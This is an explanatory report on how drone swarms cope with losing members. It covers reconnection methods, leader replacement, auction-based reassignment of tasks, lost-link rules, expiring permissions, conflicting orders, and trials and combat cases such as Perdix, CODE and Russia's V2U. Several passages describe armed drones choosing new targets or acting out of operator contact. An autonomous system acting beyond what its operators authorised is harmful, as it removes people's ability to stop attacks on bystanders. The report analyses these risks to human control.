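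Jiao and colleagues allowed more time, and the meeting-point method reconnected the swarm in all 8,000 of their simulated splits. Their own learned method also reconnected it every time, but was faster and left the drones more evenly spread. In the 5,000 larger cases, which began with 400 drones and left anywhere from 2 to 400, the learned method took 681 steps on average, compared with 1,017 for the meeting-point method. It scored 0.99 for evenness, compared with 0.35, on a scale where 1 is a perfectly even spread. An earlier learned method failed to reconnect the swarm in 425 of these cases.

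This performance takes more computing. In the larger cases, the learned method spent an average of 17.7 seconds planning on a server processor and a powerful graphics card before any drone moved, while the meeting-point method took less than a tenth of a second. Starting from settings trained in advance cut planning to 11.2 seconds but increased the number of steps by 5%. If E had to wait 17.7 seconds for its plan, a 40-second repair would take almost a minute.

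Both learned methods assume that the survivors still have an outside link. In Lin and colleagues' system, every drone reports its position by satellite, and the satellite broadcasts a full list of positions and losses, so a drone cut off from the rest of the swarm still knows where all the others are. Lin and colleagues present their results partly as a benchmark for methods that use only local information, which is reasonable, but the results do not show what E and F could do with only their own records.

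Jiao and colleagues' method requires less information, but every surviving drone must still be able to contact the ground station. Each drone reports only which neighbours it has lost, not its coordinates, and the station compares these reports with its record of the earlier network. If a neighbour of a lost drone has sent no report, the station counts that neighbour as lost too, then checks the neighbour's neighbours in the same way. The station then adjusts the learned model to the damage and broadcasts it, and each drone uses it to calculate its own movement.

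This scheme could fail if a single report goes missing. When D crashes, B, C and E should all report it. If E's report doesn't arrive, the station counts E as lost. F can still reach E, so it has nothing to report, and the station counts F as lost too. The drones left on the station's list, A, B and C, are all in one network with it, so its software would order them to hold their positions. E and F would still be flying, but nothing would try to reconnect them.

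Lin and colleagues, Jiao and colleagues, and Kent and colleagues all tested their methods only in simulation. A learned repair is also harder to reconstruct than one based on a fixed rule. If C and E flew towards each other along a stored path, an investigator can check the path, but if the station adjusted a model for that loss, the investigator needs the adjusted model and the list of losses the station used, which may be wrong.

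### Who takes over when the leader is lost

If the worker in Varadharajan and colleagues' chain fails, the relay behind it takes over and continues towards the target the operator set.

*Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms* (Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general system, in which any robot can lead. Each robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one, with its own copy of the control software and the mission goals. When two robots meet, each tries to recruit the other. The one that accepts becomes the other's "child" and brings along any robots below it. Children pass sensor information up to the brain, and movement instructions come back down, though each robot can still react to what is nearby.

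If the brain fails, the nearest robot replaces it at once and keeps the same goals and the same plan for the group's structure. A robot that loses contact with the one above it becomes the brain of its own group and keeps the robots below it.

Zhu and colleagues ran missions, including search and rescue, with a real swarm of flying and ground robots and with simulated swarms of up to 250 robots. They demonstrated several kinds of fault tolerance in simulation and on the real robots. One of their arguments for having a brain is that engineers find a group with a central coordinator easier to design.

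The new brain takes over control, meaning it distributes the work, and the operator keeps command, but only if the new brain has the operator's latest orders. If the operator told the leader to stay out of the northern half of the valley and the leader crashed before passing this on, its successor would follow the old orders. The swarm could then enter the northern half even though the replacement procedure worked correctly.

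Zhu and colleagues' robots replace their leader using only messages between nearby robots. As with re-routing, the operator learns of the change only if the designers have the swarm report it and the report can reach the operator. Where orders go through the leader, an operator who has not heard of the change may send the next order to a drone that has crashed.

A split can also leave a swarm with two leaders. If D had led the valley swarm, E would become the leader of a group made up of E and F, while A, B and C would find a new leader of their own. New orders from the station would reach only A, B and C, and the two groups might start the same work.

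When the groups meet again, one leader has to step down. In Zhu and colleagues' design, each group has a quality score, and a robot will not join a group that scores lower than its own. By default, this score is a random number, so E could end up leading the whole swarm, including the drones that had stayed in contact with the operator, while still holding the older orders. The designers can define the score differently for each mission, for instance by giving a higher score to a group that has heard from the operator more recently.

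## Reassigning the tasks of lost members

When D crashed, it left two strips of the valley, S1 and S2, unsearched. C, E and F have enough battery to take on more work. Each already has its own area to search, so it matters which drone takes which strip, and something has to stop all three from flying to the same one.

### Settling it by auction

One common method is an auction without an auctioneer. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, described two versions. In the simpler one, each member can win one task. In the other, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, it can win several. No money is involved. A bid is a score that a drone's software calculates for a task, for instance by adding points for the ground it would cover and subtracting points for the flight there. Suppose the formula gives these scores:

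| Drone | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| C | 8 | 5 |
| E | 6 | 7 |
| F | 2 | 4 |

E has already flown back within range of C, so all three drones can exchange messages, and no drone may take more than one strip. The auction then runs as follows:

1. Each drone bids on the strip that scores highest for it. C bids 8 on S1, E bids 7 on S2 and F bids 4 on S2.
2. The drones exchange tables that list the highest bid so far on each strip and the drone that made it. A drone that receives a higher bid than the one in its table stores it and passes it on.
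3. F receives E's bid of 7 and gives up S2. Its next choice is S1, but E has passed on C's bid of 8, which beats F's 2. F gets neither strip and carries on with its own area.
4. When new messages no longer change any table, C has S1 and E has S2. Their total score is 15, the best that any way of sharing out the strips could achieve.

Designers also need a rule for ties. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) gives the task to the robot with the lowest ID number, a number unrelated to how well the robot would do the job.

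In the bundle algorithm, each drone builds an ordered list of tasks, called its bundle. It starts with the task that adds most to its score, then chooses the one that adds most given the first, and so on up to a limit. Its bid for each task is the amount that task adds. If another drone outbids it on a task, it drops that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated the later bids assuming it would also do the earlier task.

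If each drone could take up to two strips, a strip might be worth 3 points less as a drone's second than as its first, because the drone would reach it later and with less battery. C would bid 8 on S1 and 2 on S2, and E would bid 7 on S2 and 3 on S1. Each would be outbid on its second strip, so the result would be the same as before.

### At least half the best score

Choi and colleagues proved that both versions settle on a plan in which no two members have the same task, provided the scores meet certain conditions. They also proved that the plan's total score is at least half the best possible.

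The auction can miss the best plan because the highest bids win first. If only E and F were bidding, E would take S2 for 7 points and F would get S1 for 2, a total of 9. Swapping the strips would give 6 + 4 = 10. If F instead scored 6 on S2 and 0 on S1, the auction would total 7 points and the best plan would total 12.

When each drone takes only one task, the auction's total score can't fall below half that of the best plan. Each winning bid can block at most two assignments in the best plan, one involving the same drone and one involving the same strip. Neither can score higher than the winning bid, or it would have won first.

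For bundles, the guarantee also requires that taking on other tasks never makes a task more valuable to a drone, a condition engineers call diminishing marginal gain, or submodularity. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) notes that many realistic problems break this condition, and that the drones may then fail to agree at all.

Repeated swapping can start if the strips lie side by side, so that a second strip is worth 3 points more to a drone instead of 3 less. C bids 8 on S1 and then 8 on S2, while E bids 7 on S2 and then 9 on S1. E wins S1 and C wins S2, so each drone loses the strip it chose first and must drop the other as well. Both bundles are then empty, and the drones can make the same bids again.

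*Greedy Decentralized Auction-based Task Allocation for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) prevents endless swapping by making at least one assignment final in every round, so the auction takes at most as many rounds as there are members. However, the swarm cannot undo an early choice that turns out badly. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which plans observations for groups of satellites, adjusts the bids so that the members can still agree even though the true scores do not meet the condition.

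Drones also need each other's latest results to bid accurately. If F does not yet know that C is going to S1, it may overvalue a task that overlaps with S1. *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) measures how much the total of such bids exceeds the value of the finished plan. The guarantee weakens as this overestimate grows.

The guarantee applies only to points. It does not mean that the swarm will search half as much ground or have a 50% chance of finding the walker.

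### Central planners and fixed successors

A central planner collects everyone's scores and compares whole plans, so it would find the 10-point plan for E and F that the auction missed. But it depends on one machine and the links to it. *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots*, a 2022 survey, likewise says that having an auctioneer generally makes choosing the winner simpler, but that the auctioneer may be a single point of failure. An auctioneer can also track whether the winner finishes the task.

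The Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised a large uncrewed aircraft, Grom, that would command up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found no public evidence that anyone has fielded it.

Each drone can also run the full planner on its own copy of the data. If the copies match, all the drones reach the same plan without exchanging bids. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six methods, including one of this kind, using simulated robots that had to visit a set of known places. In a planning test with ten places, this method produced a complete and stable plan even when half of all messages were lost, while a version of the bundle algorithm became less reliable as messages were lost.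 But the test favored the planner, because every robot started with the same data and the method needed no messages. The study also covered lost messages rather than lost robots, and after a crash the survivors' data may well differ.

The simplest method is a fixed succession rule, such as "if D is lost, C takes its strips". It needs no bids, and the operator knows the outcome in advance. But C gets S2 even if E is right above it. If a second strip is worth 3 points less, C would score 8 + 2 = 10 for doing both, compared with 15 for the auction.

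The table compares the methods when all three drones are in contact and when C has lost contact with E and F. A planner at the ground station, G, can still reach C in the second case.

| Method | All in contact | C cut off from E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, one strip each | C: S1, E: S2 | C: S1, E: S2, F: S1 |
| Auction, two strips each | C: S1, E: S2 | C: both, E: both |
| Central planner at G, one strip each | C: S1, E: S2 | C: S1, nobody: S2 |
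| Fixed rule: C takes over | C: both | C: both |
| Fixed rule: C, or E if C is unreachable | C: both | C: both, E: both |

### When two drones do the same task

In the first row of the table, no drone breaks a rule. C receives no higher bid for S1 and takes it. E outbids F on S2, and F takes S1 because its bid of 2 is the highest in its group. Each group has a valid plan, but both groups search S1. When the groups rejoin and exchange tables, C's bid of 8 beats F's bid of 2, so F gives up S1.

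The same thing can happen without a split between groups. If D's radio fails but D keeps flying, it may continue to search S1 while C searches it too.

Searching the same area twice wastes time and battery power, though the second search may find a walker the first drone missed. The Automotive Research Center's *Autonomous Multi-UAV Reconnaissance in a Complex Environment*, a project with US Army participants, treats this as a trade-off because assigning several robots to the same task makes success more likely but takes longer.

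If the task is irreversible, doing it twice does harm. Two drones might each deliver a full dose of medicine to the same patient, or a second attack drone might strike after rescuers have reached the people hit by the first. F can yield when the groups rejoin, but that does not undo what it has already done.

No reassignment method can entirely remove the problem that survivors may be unable to tell whether a silent drone is still working. They can either take over its task and risk doing it twice, or leave it and risk its never being done. Doing the task twice is usually the better risk in a search but the worse one in an attack. Designers can set a different rule for each kind of task, but a single rule for the whole swarm will suit only one of them.

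One safeguard is a lease, a permission that expires. *HearthNet* (2026) describes its use in a smart home run by software agents. When an agent fails, the system reissues its unfinished task only if another working agent can do it and a separate agent grants a new lease under the current rules. Otherwise the system tries again later or refers the task to the operator. If the failed agent restarts and tries to use an expired lease, the system refuses its command.

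In a swarm, D's permission to carry out an irreversible task could expire after five minutes. A working D with a dead radio would then have to stop, and another drone could safely take over after that. This works only if the drones' clocks agree and D's software still obeys the limit. A drone that could not reach whoever grants permission would have to leave the task alone.

### Old bids and unfinished work

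D had won S1 and S2 before it crashed, so its bids are still in the survivors' tables. If D bid 9 for S1, C's bid of 8 cannot win until the drones delete D's entry. Deleting it once may not be enough, since drones pass on bids that other drones made. If E's table still contains D's 9 when the groups rejoin, that bid could spread again and reassign S1 to D.

Designers use timestamps to prevent this. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) describes lists in which each drone stores the highest bid for each task, the winner and the time it received the information, so that its software can tell newer records from older ones. Timestamps do not always help when messages go missing. Lott and Honary cite earlier tests of the bundle algorithm over unreliable networks in which some tasks were duplicated and no drone took others.

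A bid can also go out of date while the drone that made it is still flying. Suppose F has searched most of S1 by the time the groups rejoin, and C has barely started. C's old bid of 8 still beats F's old bid of 2, so unless the software recalculates both bids first, F would leave a nearly finished strip to C, which would have to search most of it again.

The same applies to work D had already done. If D had searched four-fifths of S1, the survivors can limit their search to the rest only if D's progress and pictures reached another member before the crash. The Army-linked project plans to copy important data to several drones for this reason.

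Sometimes a task needs a new owner even though its current owner is still sending signals. E might have a broken camera but keep its claim to S2 by continuing to send hello messages. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for software agents, addresses this by requiring some agents to send a progress count with each regular signal. If the count stops rising for too long during active work, the server marks the agent as stalled. A drone could report the area it has photographed in the same way. This would detect a drone that had stopped taking pictures, but not one whose pictures were all blurred.

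### Scores that reward the wrong thing

An auction can work as designed and still give a task to the wrong drone, because the bids reflect only the factors in the formula. If the formula rewards the area searched per minute, a drone may win an open hillside and leave the wooded gully, where the walker is more likely to be, until last.

Two reasonable aims can lead to different plans. Lott and Honary scored their robots on the longest route any robot travelled, which roughly determines when the job is finished, and on the total distance the team travelled. No method did best on both measures when messages were being lost. Minimising total distance can favour giving neighbouring tasks to one robot. In the valley, E could search both strips while C saves its battery, even though the walker would then wait longer for help.

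Under the bundle algorithm, drones bid on tasks one at a time, which can produce awkward routes. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) had robots bid on groups of neighbouring tasks instead. When the aim was to keep the team's total travel low, the resulting plans were typically 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the best possible than the bundle algorithm's.

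### Who decided that C would search S1?

People made most of the decisions that determined the result. The operator provided the task list by ordering a search of the valley in strips. Engineers wrote the scoring formula and the rule that the highest bid wins. Whoever configured the swarm set the limit of one strip per drone and the boundaries of the flight area. After the crash, the drones' software calculated the winner from their positions and battery levels.

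Nobody chose C, and perhaps nobody had considered the loss of D in particular. An operator with the same data could have calculated the result in advance, but the data did not exist until D crashed.

In the Army-linked project, too, a platoon leader defines the reconnaissance tasks and the drones negotiate which of them does each one. Armed swarms can leave more to the software. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, Ukrainian forces use software from the company Swarmer that lets drones decide among themselves which will attack first and when. The Straits Times describes an early use in which one operator found a target with a scout drone and two bombers then engaged it automatically, so a person decided what to attack.

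### Taking over a task or creating one

When E takes S2, only the name beside the task changes, and the list of tasks stays as the operator approved it. Suppose E's camera then picks up a red jacket on a slope outside both strips, and its software adds "photograph the jacket" to the list. The operator may want this, and may have permitted it beforehand by ordering the swarm to investigate any sign of the walker. But it is a new task, and it was not added to make up for the loss of D.

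A harder case arises when the task's description stays the same but its target changes. Suppose D was following a person in a red jacket when it crashed, and E takes over "follow the person in the red jacket". By the time E arrives, two people in red jackets are on the path. E's software has to pick one, and if it picks the wrong one, the log may still show an ordinary transfer from D to E.

How much the new drone has to choose depends on how the task defines its object:

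- **A fixed place**, such as the corners of S1, leaves almost nothing to choose, as long as E's position is accurate.
- **A particular object**, such as the person D was filming, requires E to recognise that person again. D's last pictures and position would help, if they reached E.
- **A description**, such as "a person in a red jacket", leaves E to choose among everything that fits.

In an armed swarm, reassigning a task can decide who or what is hit. The Straits Times reports that operators of Nemyx, swarming software from the company Auterion, select a target and the software does the rest. Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, says that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. If the second drone attacks the same vehicle that the operator selected, this is reassignment. If that vehicle has driven off and the drone attacks a similar one nearby, the software has selected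 a new target, which is different under the legal rules on selecting targets. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator needs the record of the transfer, both drones' images and the stored definition of the task.

### Takeover by sight

A drone that sees another fail can take over its task without receiving a message. Russia's V2U attack drones reportedly do this with the help of coloured wings. Their queue of targets serves as a fixed succession rule, and they detect losses by camera instead of waiting for a hello timer to expire.

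Seeing the drone ahead miss is better evidence than silence that its target still needs to be attacked. Losing sight of that drone is no better than silence, because it may have crashed or may be behind smoke. Suppose three drones have three targets, and the second drone jumps the queue, as The Straits Times warns could happen. The first two drones could both attack the first target and the third drone could attack the second, leaving the last target untouched. The duplicate attack could not be undone, and because the drones exchange no messages, the second drone would not receive a higher bid that would make it give up the first target.

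The evidence for this scheme is thin. CSIS thinks the drones may recognise each other by their wing markings, but calls this an inference it cannot confirm. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) notes that Ukrainian military intelligence did not address whether the drones can swarm.

In the best-known V2U attack, seven of the drones struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, according to the Ukrainian communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov. He said that they had apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, and formed a circle before diving. CSIS describes them as having left a preplanned mission. Neither he nor CSIS says that the loss of a drone prompted the change. If these accounts are right, the drones added new targets to their list and may not have been taking over a lost drone's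 targets.

It is uncertain whether an operator had any part in it. CSIS reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 still had mobile-network modems, which an operator could have used to reach them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external communication system, so an operator could not have stopped them from taking over a target or choosing a new one.

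## When the link to the operator is lost

After launch, an operator cannot reach a drone that has no modem. Other swarms start a mission in contact with their operators but lose the link during it, often while most or all of their drones are still flying. Their behaviour then depends on the lost-link rule set before take-off.

A swarm can lose contact with its operator during normal operation. *Facultative Swarming* treats this as an expected part of searching underground, where winding passages cut off the signal. A military swarm may also stop transmitting on purpose, because an enemy can detect and locate the swarm's radio link to its operator. The drones can then follow one another by camera. A drone that has only stopped transmitting may still receive a recall, although it can't confirm receipt, while a drone deep in a tunnel can't receive one at all.

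### Five lost-link rules

Some robots first try to regain contact. A ground robot, for example, can retrace its path to the last place where it had a signal. *When Good Comms Go Bad* describes four recovery behaviours for simulated robot teams and predicts that recovery will work better in larger teams, because they have more robots to reconnect to. If a drone has no recovery behaviour, or recovery fails, it follows one of the rules in the table.

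| Rule | In a search | In a delivery | In an armed mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Brings back pictures nobody has seen, but leaves ground unsearched | Keeps the parcel safe, but late | Ends the attack, but may carry live explosives back over friendly troops |
| Land | Saves battery, but may strand the drone and its pictures | Can be dangerous over a street | Leaves a weapon on the ground for anyone to find |
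| Hold | Keeps a relay in place while a short interruption passes | Uses battery the drone needs for the way home | Keeps the target in view, but makes the drone easier to shoot down |
| Continue to a time limit | Covers more ground, and limits how long the operator waits for news | Can finish a delivery that is nearly done | Gets through brief jamming, but nobody can call off an attack in that time |
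| Continue to the end | Suits a tunnel, where the robot will be out of contact for most of the job | Suits a drop point that people cannot enter | Gets through long jamming, but the operator's information may be badly out of date by the attack |

In a search, taking photographs for a few more minutes harms nobody, so there is a good case for continuing until a drone finds something. But if F photographs the walker and then spends half an hour finishing its area, the rule delays the rescue by half an hour. It would be better for F to keep searching until its software marks a possible sighting, and then head back towards the station immediately.

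What a delivery drone should do when it loses contact depends largely on where it is. If it is 200 m short of a clinic, with five kilometres of town behind it, it will fly over fewer people by carrying on than by turning back. Lowering the parcel may still require contact, since someone may need to confirm that the ground below is clear. Designers can let the drone fly to the clinic without contact, wait there for a few minutes, and take the parcel home if contact does not return.

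The main argument for letting an armed swarm continue after it loses contact is that, if it had to return, anyone with a jammer could send it home. But the same jamming blocks the order to stop. If a bus full of passengers pulls up beside the target after the operator has approved the attack, the operator may learn of it from another source and be unable to tell the drones. One compromise is to let the drones fly and search without contact but not attack. An enemy with a good jammer would still escape, however. Calling off the attack also leaves the drones in the air with explosives on board, and a drone built for a one-way flight may be unable to land safely.

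The rule also has to suit a drone's place in the network. Suppose the station's transmitter fails for a minute, and A and B return at once while the others hold. By the time the transmitter works again, A and B may have flown out of range of the other drones, leaving the operator in contact with only those two. The drones nearest the station may need to hold longest because the rest depend on them for their link to the operator.

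### A recall that reaches only part of the swarm

In the earlier example, suppose the operator learns that the walker is safe at a bus stop just as D crashes, before E has moved to close the gap, and recalls the swarm. A, B and C receive the order and turn back. E and F do not receive it, and their lost-link rule lets them continue searching for 120 seconds after their last contact before they return.

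At 15 metres per second, each drone can fly another 1.8 km in 120 seconds. If the operator had sent the recall 50 seconds after the crash, 70 seconds would have remained, enough to fly 1,050 m. A drone working back and forth across a slope will end up much closer than that, but an operator who has only E's last position must allow for a circle with a radius of 1.8 km, or about 10 square kilometres.

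E's software may also start the clock late, when its hello timer for D runs out. That can add 6 seconds and 90 m to the outward flight, which enlarges the circle to about 11 square kilometres. The battery must also cover the return flight, which can take up to two more minutes, so a 120-second limit can use four minutes of battery before the drone is back where it lost contact.

All five drones followed their instructions. A, B and C obeyed the recall, and E and F acted under a permission that had not yet run out. An investigator would want to know who chose 120 seconds and why, and whether the operator's display distinguished between recalls sent and recalls received. If the screen showed five drones returning when only three had acknowledged the order, the operator had no reason to warn anyone about the other two.

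### Contact inside the swarm and contact with people

Suppose the station's radio fails but all the drones keep working. The valley network loses the links G–A and G–B and keeps the other five, so every drone can still reach every other. The drones can re-route messages, replace a leader and hold auctions, and any check of the network among them will show no fault. But nobody outside the swarm can see what it is doing or change it.

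If E's software restarts its 120-second limit whenever any message arrives, it will not detect this loss, because F's hellos will restart the limit every two seconds for as long as the two fly together. Only a message that originated with the operator should restart it. Even then, a station can send such messages automatically while nobody is at the desk, so a signal from G shows that the radio works but not that anyone is watching.

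Suppose drone F photographs the walker while the station's radio is down. The picture can reach every other drone, and the swarm's software may mark the search as complete, but the rescuers learn nothing until the radio works again or a drone carries the picture back. Whether a tester records a success depends on whether they count every find made by the swarm or only those that reach a person.

A milder version of the problem appears in *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026), in which simulated patrol robots balance reporting to a base station against continuing the patrol. The patrol held up well when the robots had less bandwidth. But in a swarm of 15, the average delay in the base station's picture of the area grew by 15% and the worst delay by 10%, which measuring only the patrol would not have shown.

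### Permissions that expire

The 120-second limit resembles the leases that can stop two drones from doing the same task, but it covers everything the operator has delegated. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) compares methods, including one in which a drone's claim to a place in a formation expires unless the drone keeps refreshing it. Once the claim expires, other drones can bid for the place. An operator's permission can work the same way, with the station sending the refreshes.

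Choosing the time limit involves the same trade-off as setting the hello timer. Suppose the station renews the permission every 30 seconds, and the permission lapses only after four renewals in a row fail. If each renewal to A has an independent 20% chance of failing, A's permission will lapse by accident about once every six and a half hours of flight.

F is four radio links from the station. If each link loses 20% of messages and nothing resends them, 59% of F's renewals fail, and its permission lapses about every nine minutes. Doubling the limit to 240 seconds lengthens that interval to about 80 minutes, but lets F fly 3.6 km after a missed recall. Having the relays resend lost renewals is better because it makes accidental lapses rarer without letting F fly longer out of contact.

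Renewals can also arrive late. If a relay stores one for a minute before F comes into range, and F's software restarts the full 120 seconds on arrival, F may act on a permission that is three minutes old. To prevent this, the software has to subtract the message's age from the 120 seconds, which requires the station's and the drone's clocks to agree.

A single limit rarely suits every action. The operator might let a drone take photographs until its battery runs low, follow a person for two minutes, and release a load only while in contact. If the drone cannot stop an action once it has begun, the limit must apply to the effect as well as the start. Under a two-minute limit, if a drone drops a load after 119 seconds and the load takes five seconds to fall, it lands after the permission has expired.

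A drone also needs a next step for when its permission expires, and that step must work without messages. If the permission expired because the drone can't reach the station, the drone can't ask the station what to do.

### Stale orders and conflicting orders

An order becomes stale when a later one replaces it, but it can keep circulating in the swarm. Suppose the report about the bus stop was wrong, and the operator orders the drones to resume the search a minute after recalling them. One drone has stored the recall and passes it to E after E has received the order to resume. If E's software follows whichever order arrived last, E will return home.

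The usual solution is to number the orders. If the original search was order 6, the recall order 7 and the resumed search order 8, E's software can discard order 7 if it arrives after order 8. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a related safeguard in a fleet of 96 robots that send their experience to a shared learning system. If a robot's control software crashes while waiting for its next action, the system starts a replacement with a new identity. The action calculated for the old software carries the old identity, so the replacement discards it and begins again after the robot has been reset. These actions come from a computer rather than an operator, but either kind of instruction may no longer fit the robot's situation when it arrives.

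Any two drones comparing the same two orders must also choose the same one. Suppose C, which has the recall, meets E, which still has the search order, and each adopts whichever order it received last. C takes up the search and E goes home, so their orders still differ. If both instead follow the order with the higher number, both go home.

Comparing order numbers can give the wrong result if a leader inside the swarm also issues orders. While E leads its group of two, it might send F orders 7, 8 and 9. When the groups rejoin, E's order 9 would outrank the operator's recall, which was order 7. The software therefore needs to check who issued each order before it compares the numbers, so that a drone's order can never replace the operator's. If two people can command the swarm, someone must also decide beforehand which of them has priority.

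When the software cannot tell which of two conflicting orders is newer, designers can have it follow the more restrictive one, so that "stop" overrides "continue". This is safer where continuing could do harm, but it makes the swarm easy to disrupt. An enemy who recorded yesterday's recall order could broadcast it again today, so the drones must check that an order is genuine and belongs to the current mission.

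Robots can also settle conflicts as they discover them. The U.S. Army's *Army technique enhances robot battlefield operations* describes robots that choose their next tasks without checking with the team. Each robot shares its choice, selected robots remember it, and others can ask them whether anyone already plans to do a given task. Bradley Woosley, an Army researcher, says the robots deal with conflicts as they find them while moving in and out of range. This works when two robots are heading for the same place, because one can turn round, but it is too late once a drone has carried out an order. If E has delivered a parcel before learning that the operator cancelled the delivery, comparing order numbers will only show which order was newer.

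### Late commands and the case for waiting

Even with a working link, an operator may be acting on an outdated picture of the swarm. If pictures take five seconds to arrive and commands take another five to go out, a drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 150 metres between the time a picture is taken and the time it receives a command based on that picture. It travels even farther if the operator needs time to think.

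*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* studied people guiding a swarm in a simple foraging task. A delay made them worse at the task, but a display that predicted the swarm's current state could compensate. But if such a display has no record that D crashed, it will keep predicting the movements of a swarm that still includes D.

The study also introduced neglect benevolence, the idea that an operator may need to leave a swarm alone to settle before sending the next command. A command sets off a series of adjustments as members react to one another. If a second command arrives during these adjustments, the swarm is only partly rearranged, and some of its members may be at the edge of radio range.

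*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defined the idea. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* considered an operator who wants to divert a swarm from one goal to another. Earlier research had found that giving the new command as soon as possible did not always get the swarm to the second goal soonest. To study how well people judge when to give the command, the researchers created a task in which a swarm changes shape and compared people's timing with the best possible timing.

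The recall in the valley shows how waiting can help. Suppose the lost-link rule tells E and F to reconnect before doing anything else. Without a recall, E would fly 600 m towards C and be back in range after 40 seconds. But if the operator recalls every drone immediately, C flies towards the station as fast as E follows, and if both fly in the same direction, the gap stays at 1.6 km until C stops. Recalling the drones within reach therefore removes the relay that would have passed the recall on to E and F.

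The operator can do better by recalling only B at first. A and C hold their positions for 40 seconds, E comes back into range with F behind it, and the recall then reaches all of them. The times in the table start at D's crash and leave out the few seconds it takes to notice the loss.

| Plan | B turns back | A and C turn back | The recall reaches E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall everyone at once | 0 s | 0 s | Not while C keeps flying away |
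| Recall B, hold A and C, then recall the rest | 0 s | 40 s | After 40 s |

This works only if the operator knows that E and F are on their way. If both have crashed, holding A and C wastes battery, so the operator needs a time limit for waiting.

Waiting is also harder to justify when the new command is an order to stop. Research on neglect benevolence measures performance, such as how long a swarm takes to reach a new goal. If two armed drones that the operator can still reach are about to attack the wrong vehicle, it doesn't matter how disordered the formation will be after they stop.

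### What CODE's aircraft did without contact

The CODE programme, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, set out to develop software that would let existing uncrewed aircraft carry on as a group when jamming cut them off. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* describes how the aircraft propose actions to a supervisor, who approves or rejects them under established rules of engagement. Once communications fail, however, the aircraft can't send proposals or receive answers.

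DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. A mission commander supervised the aircraft until they lost communications, after which they kept to the mission plan without live human direction. According to Army Technology, the aircraft had received their objectives from a human commander. They then worked together, without communications or satellite positioning, to find and engage targets protected by a simulated air-defence system. Some of these targets were pre-planned, and others, called "pop-up" targets, appeared during the mission.

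Another demonstration took place at Yuma in February 2019, with six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones. DARPA (2019) says the swarm achieved its objectives even when communications were offline and GPS was unavailable. Over four runs, the team activated various virtual targets and threats. People in an operations centre beside the runway tracked the aircraft on a map, but a commander facing real jamming might not have that view.

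Before contact ended, people had set the objectives and the plan, and they could have approved each pre-planned target individually. Pop-up targets had not yet appeared, so people could at most have approved a kind of target and the conditions for engaging it. When communications were lost, this advance permission replaced case-by-case approval for pop-up targets. Lawyers and diplomats dispute whether such permission counts as human control.

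DARPA judged success by whether the aircraft achieved their objectives, which doesn't show whether people could have stopped them. Testing that would require cancelling the mission while the aircraft were out of contact, then recording how long each one kept following the old orders and what it did in that time.

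## What trials and combat use show

Few public reports describe a swarm outside simulation that lost a machine and then changed what it was doing. The clearest comes from India, where Business Standard reported in June 2026 that when one searching drone flew home with a low battery, the others divided its area among themselves. *T-REX Demo*, from the American arms company Lockheed Martin, describes a formation that kept working while two of its drones were out of contact. Better-known demonstrations often involved no reported loss.

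Researchers have disabled real robots in laboratories, as Bjerknes and Winfield did with their e-pucks. The table covers outdoor trials, shows and combat use.

| Case | Machines | Loss | What the others changed | What people did | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, California, 2016 | 103 | None made public | Not described | Chose each mission | The Pentagon, with a television crew present |
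| Search trial near Delhi, 2026 | Number not given | One drone left with a low battery | Divided up its search area | Approved attacks, in a separate exercise | The two companies that ran it |
| Lockheed Martin's drone barrier | Several | Two drones briefly out of contact | The barrier stayed "effective" | Switched the drones to attack mode | The company |
| Auterion's tank attack, Maryland, 2026 | 5 | None before impact | Nothing | Chose five aim points and pressed the button | The company, with a reporter present |
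| Swarmer's software in Ukraine, since 2024 | Up to about 25 at once | Combat losses, with no public count | Roles and routes, reportedly | Chose targets or attacked by hand | The company and one analyst |
| Ukrainian cargo flights, 2026 | Number not given | None described | Nothing claimed | Set the area and flew the last minutes by hand | Ukraine's defence ministry |
| Sydney light show, 2026 | About 1,000 | 89 | Nothing reported | Halted the fleet and sent the rest home | The show's operator |

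### What "self-healing" meant for Perdix

In October 2016, three US fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California. Each drone weighed 290 grams and could fly for more than 20 minutes. When the Department of Defense announced the test in January 2017, it listed "self-healing" among the behaviours the swarm had demonstrated, without defining the word or saying how many drones had dropped out.

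William Roper, who ran the Pentagon office behind the test, came closest to explaining "self-healing" when he said that the swarm had no leader and could "gracefully adapt to drones entering or exiting the team". The Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet* makes the same point about changes in drone numbers. Self-healing therefore probably meant that the drones rearranged themselves when their number changed. That would be self-repair if a drone had been lost, but neither source describes a loss.

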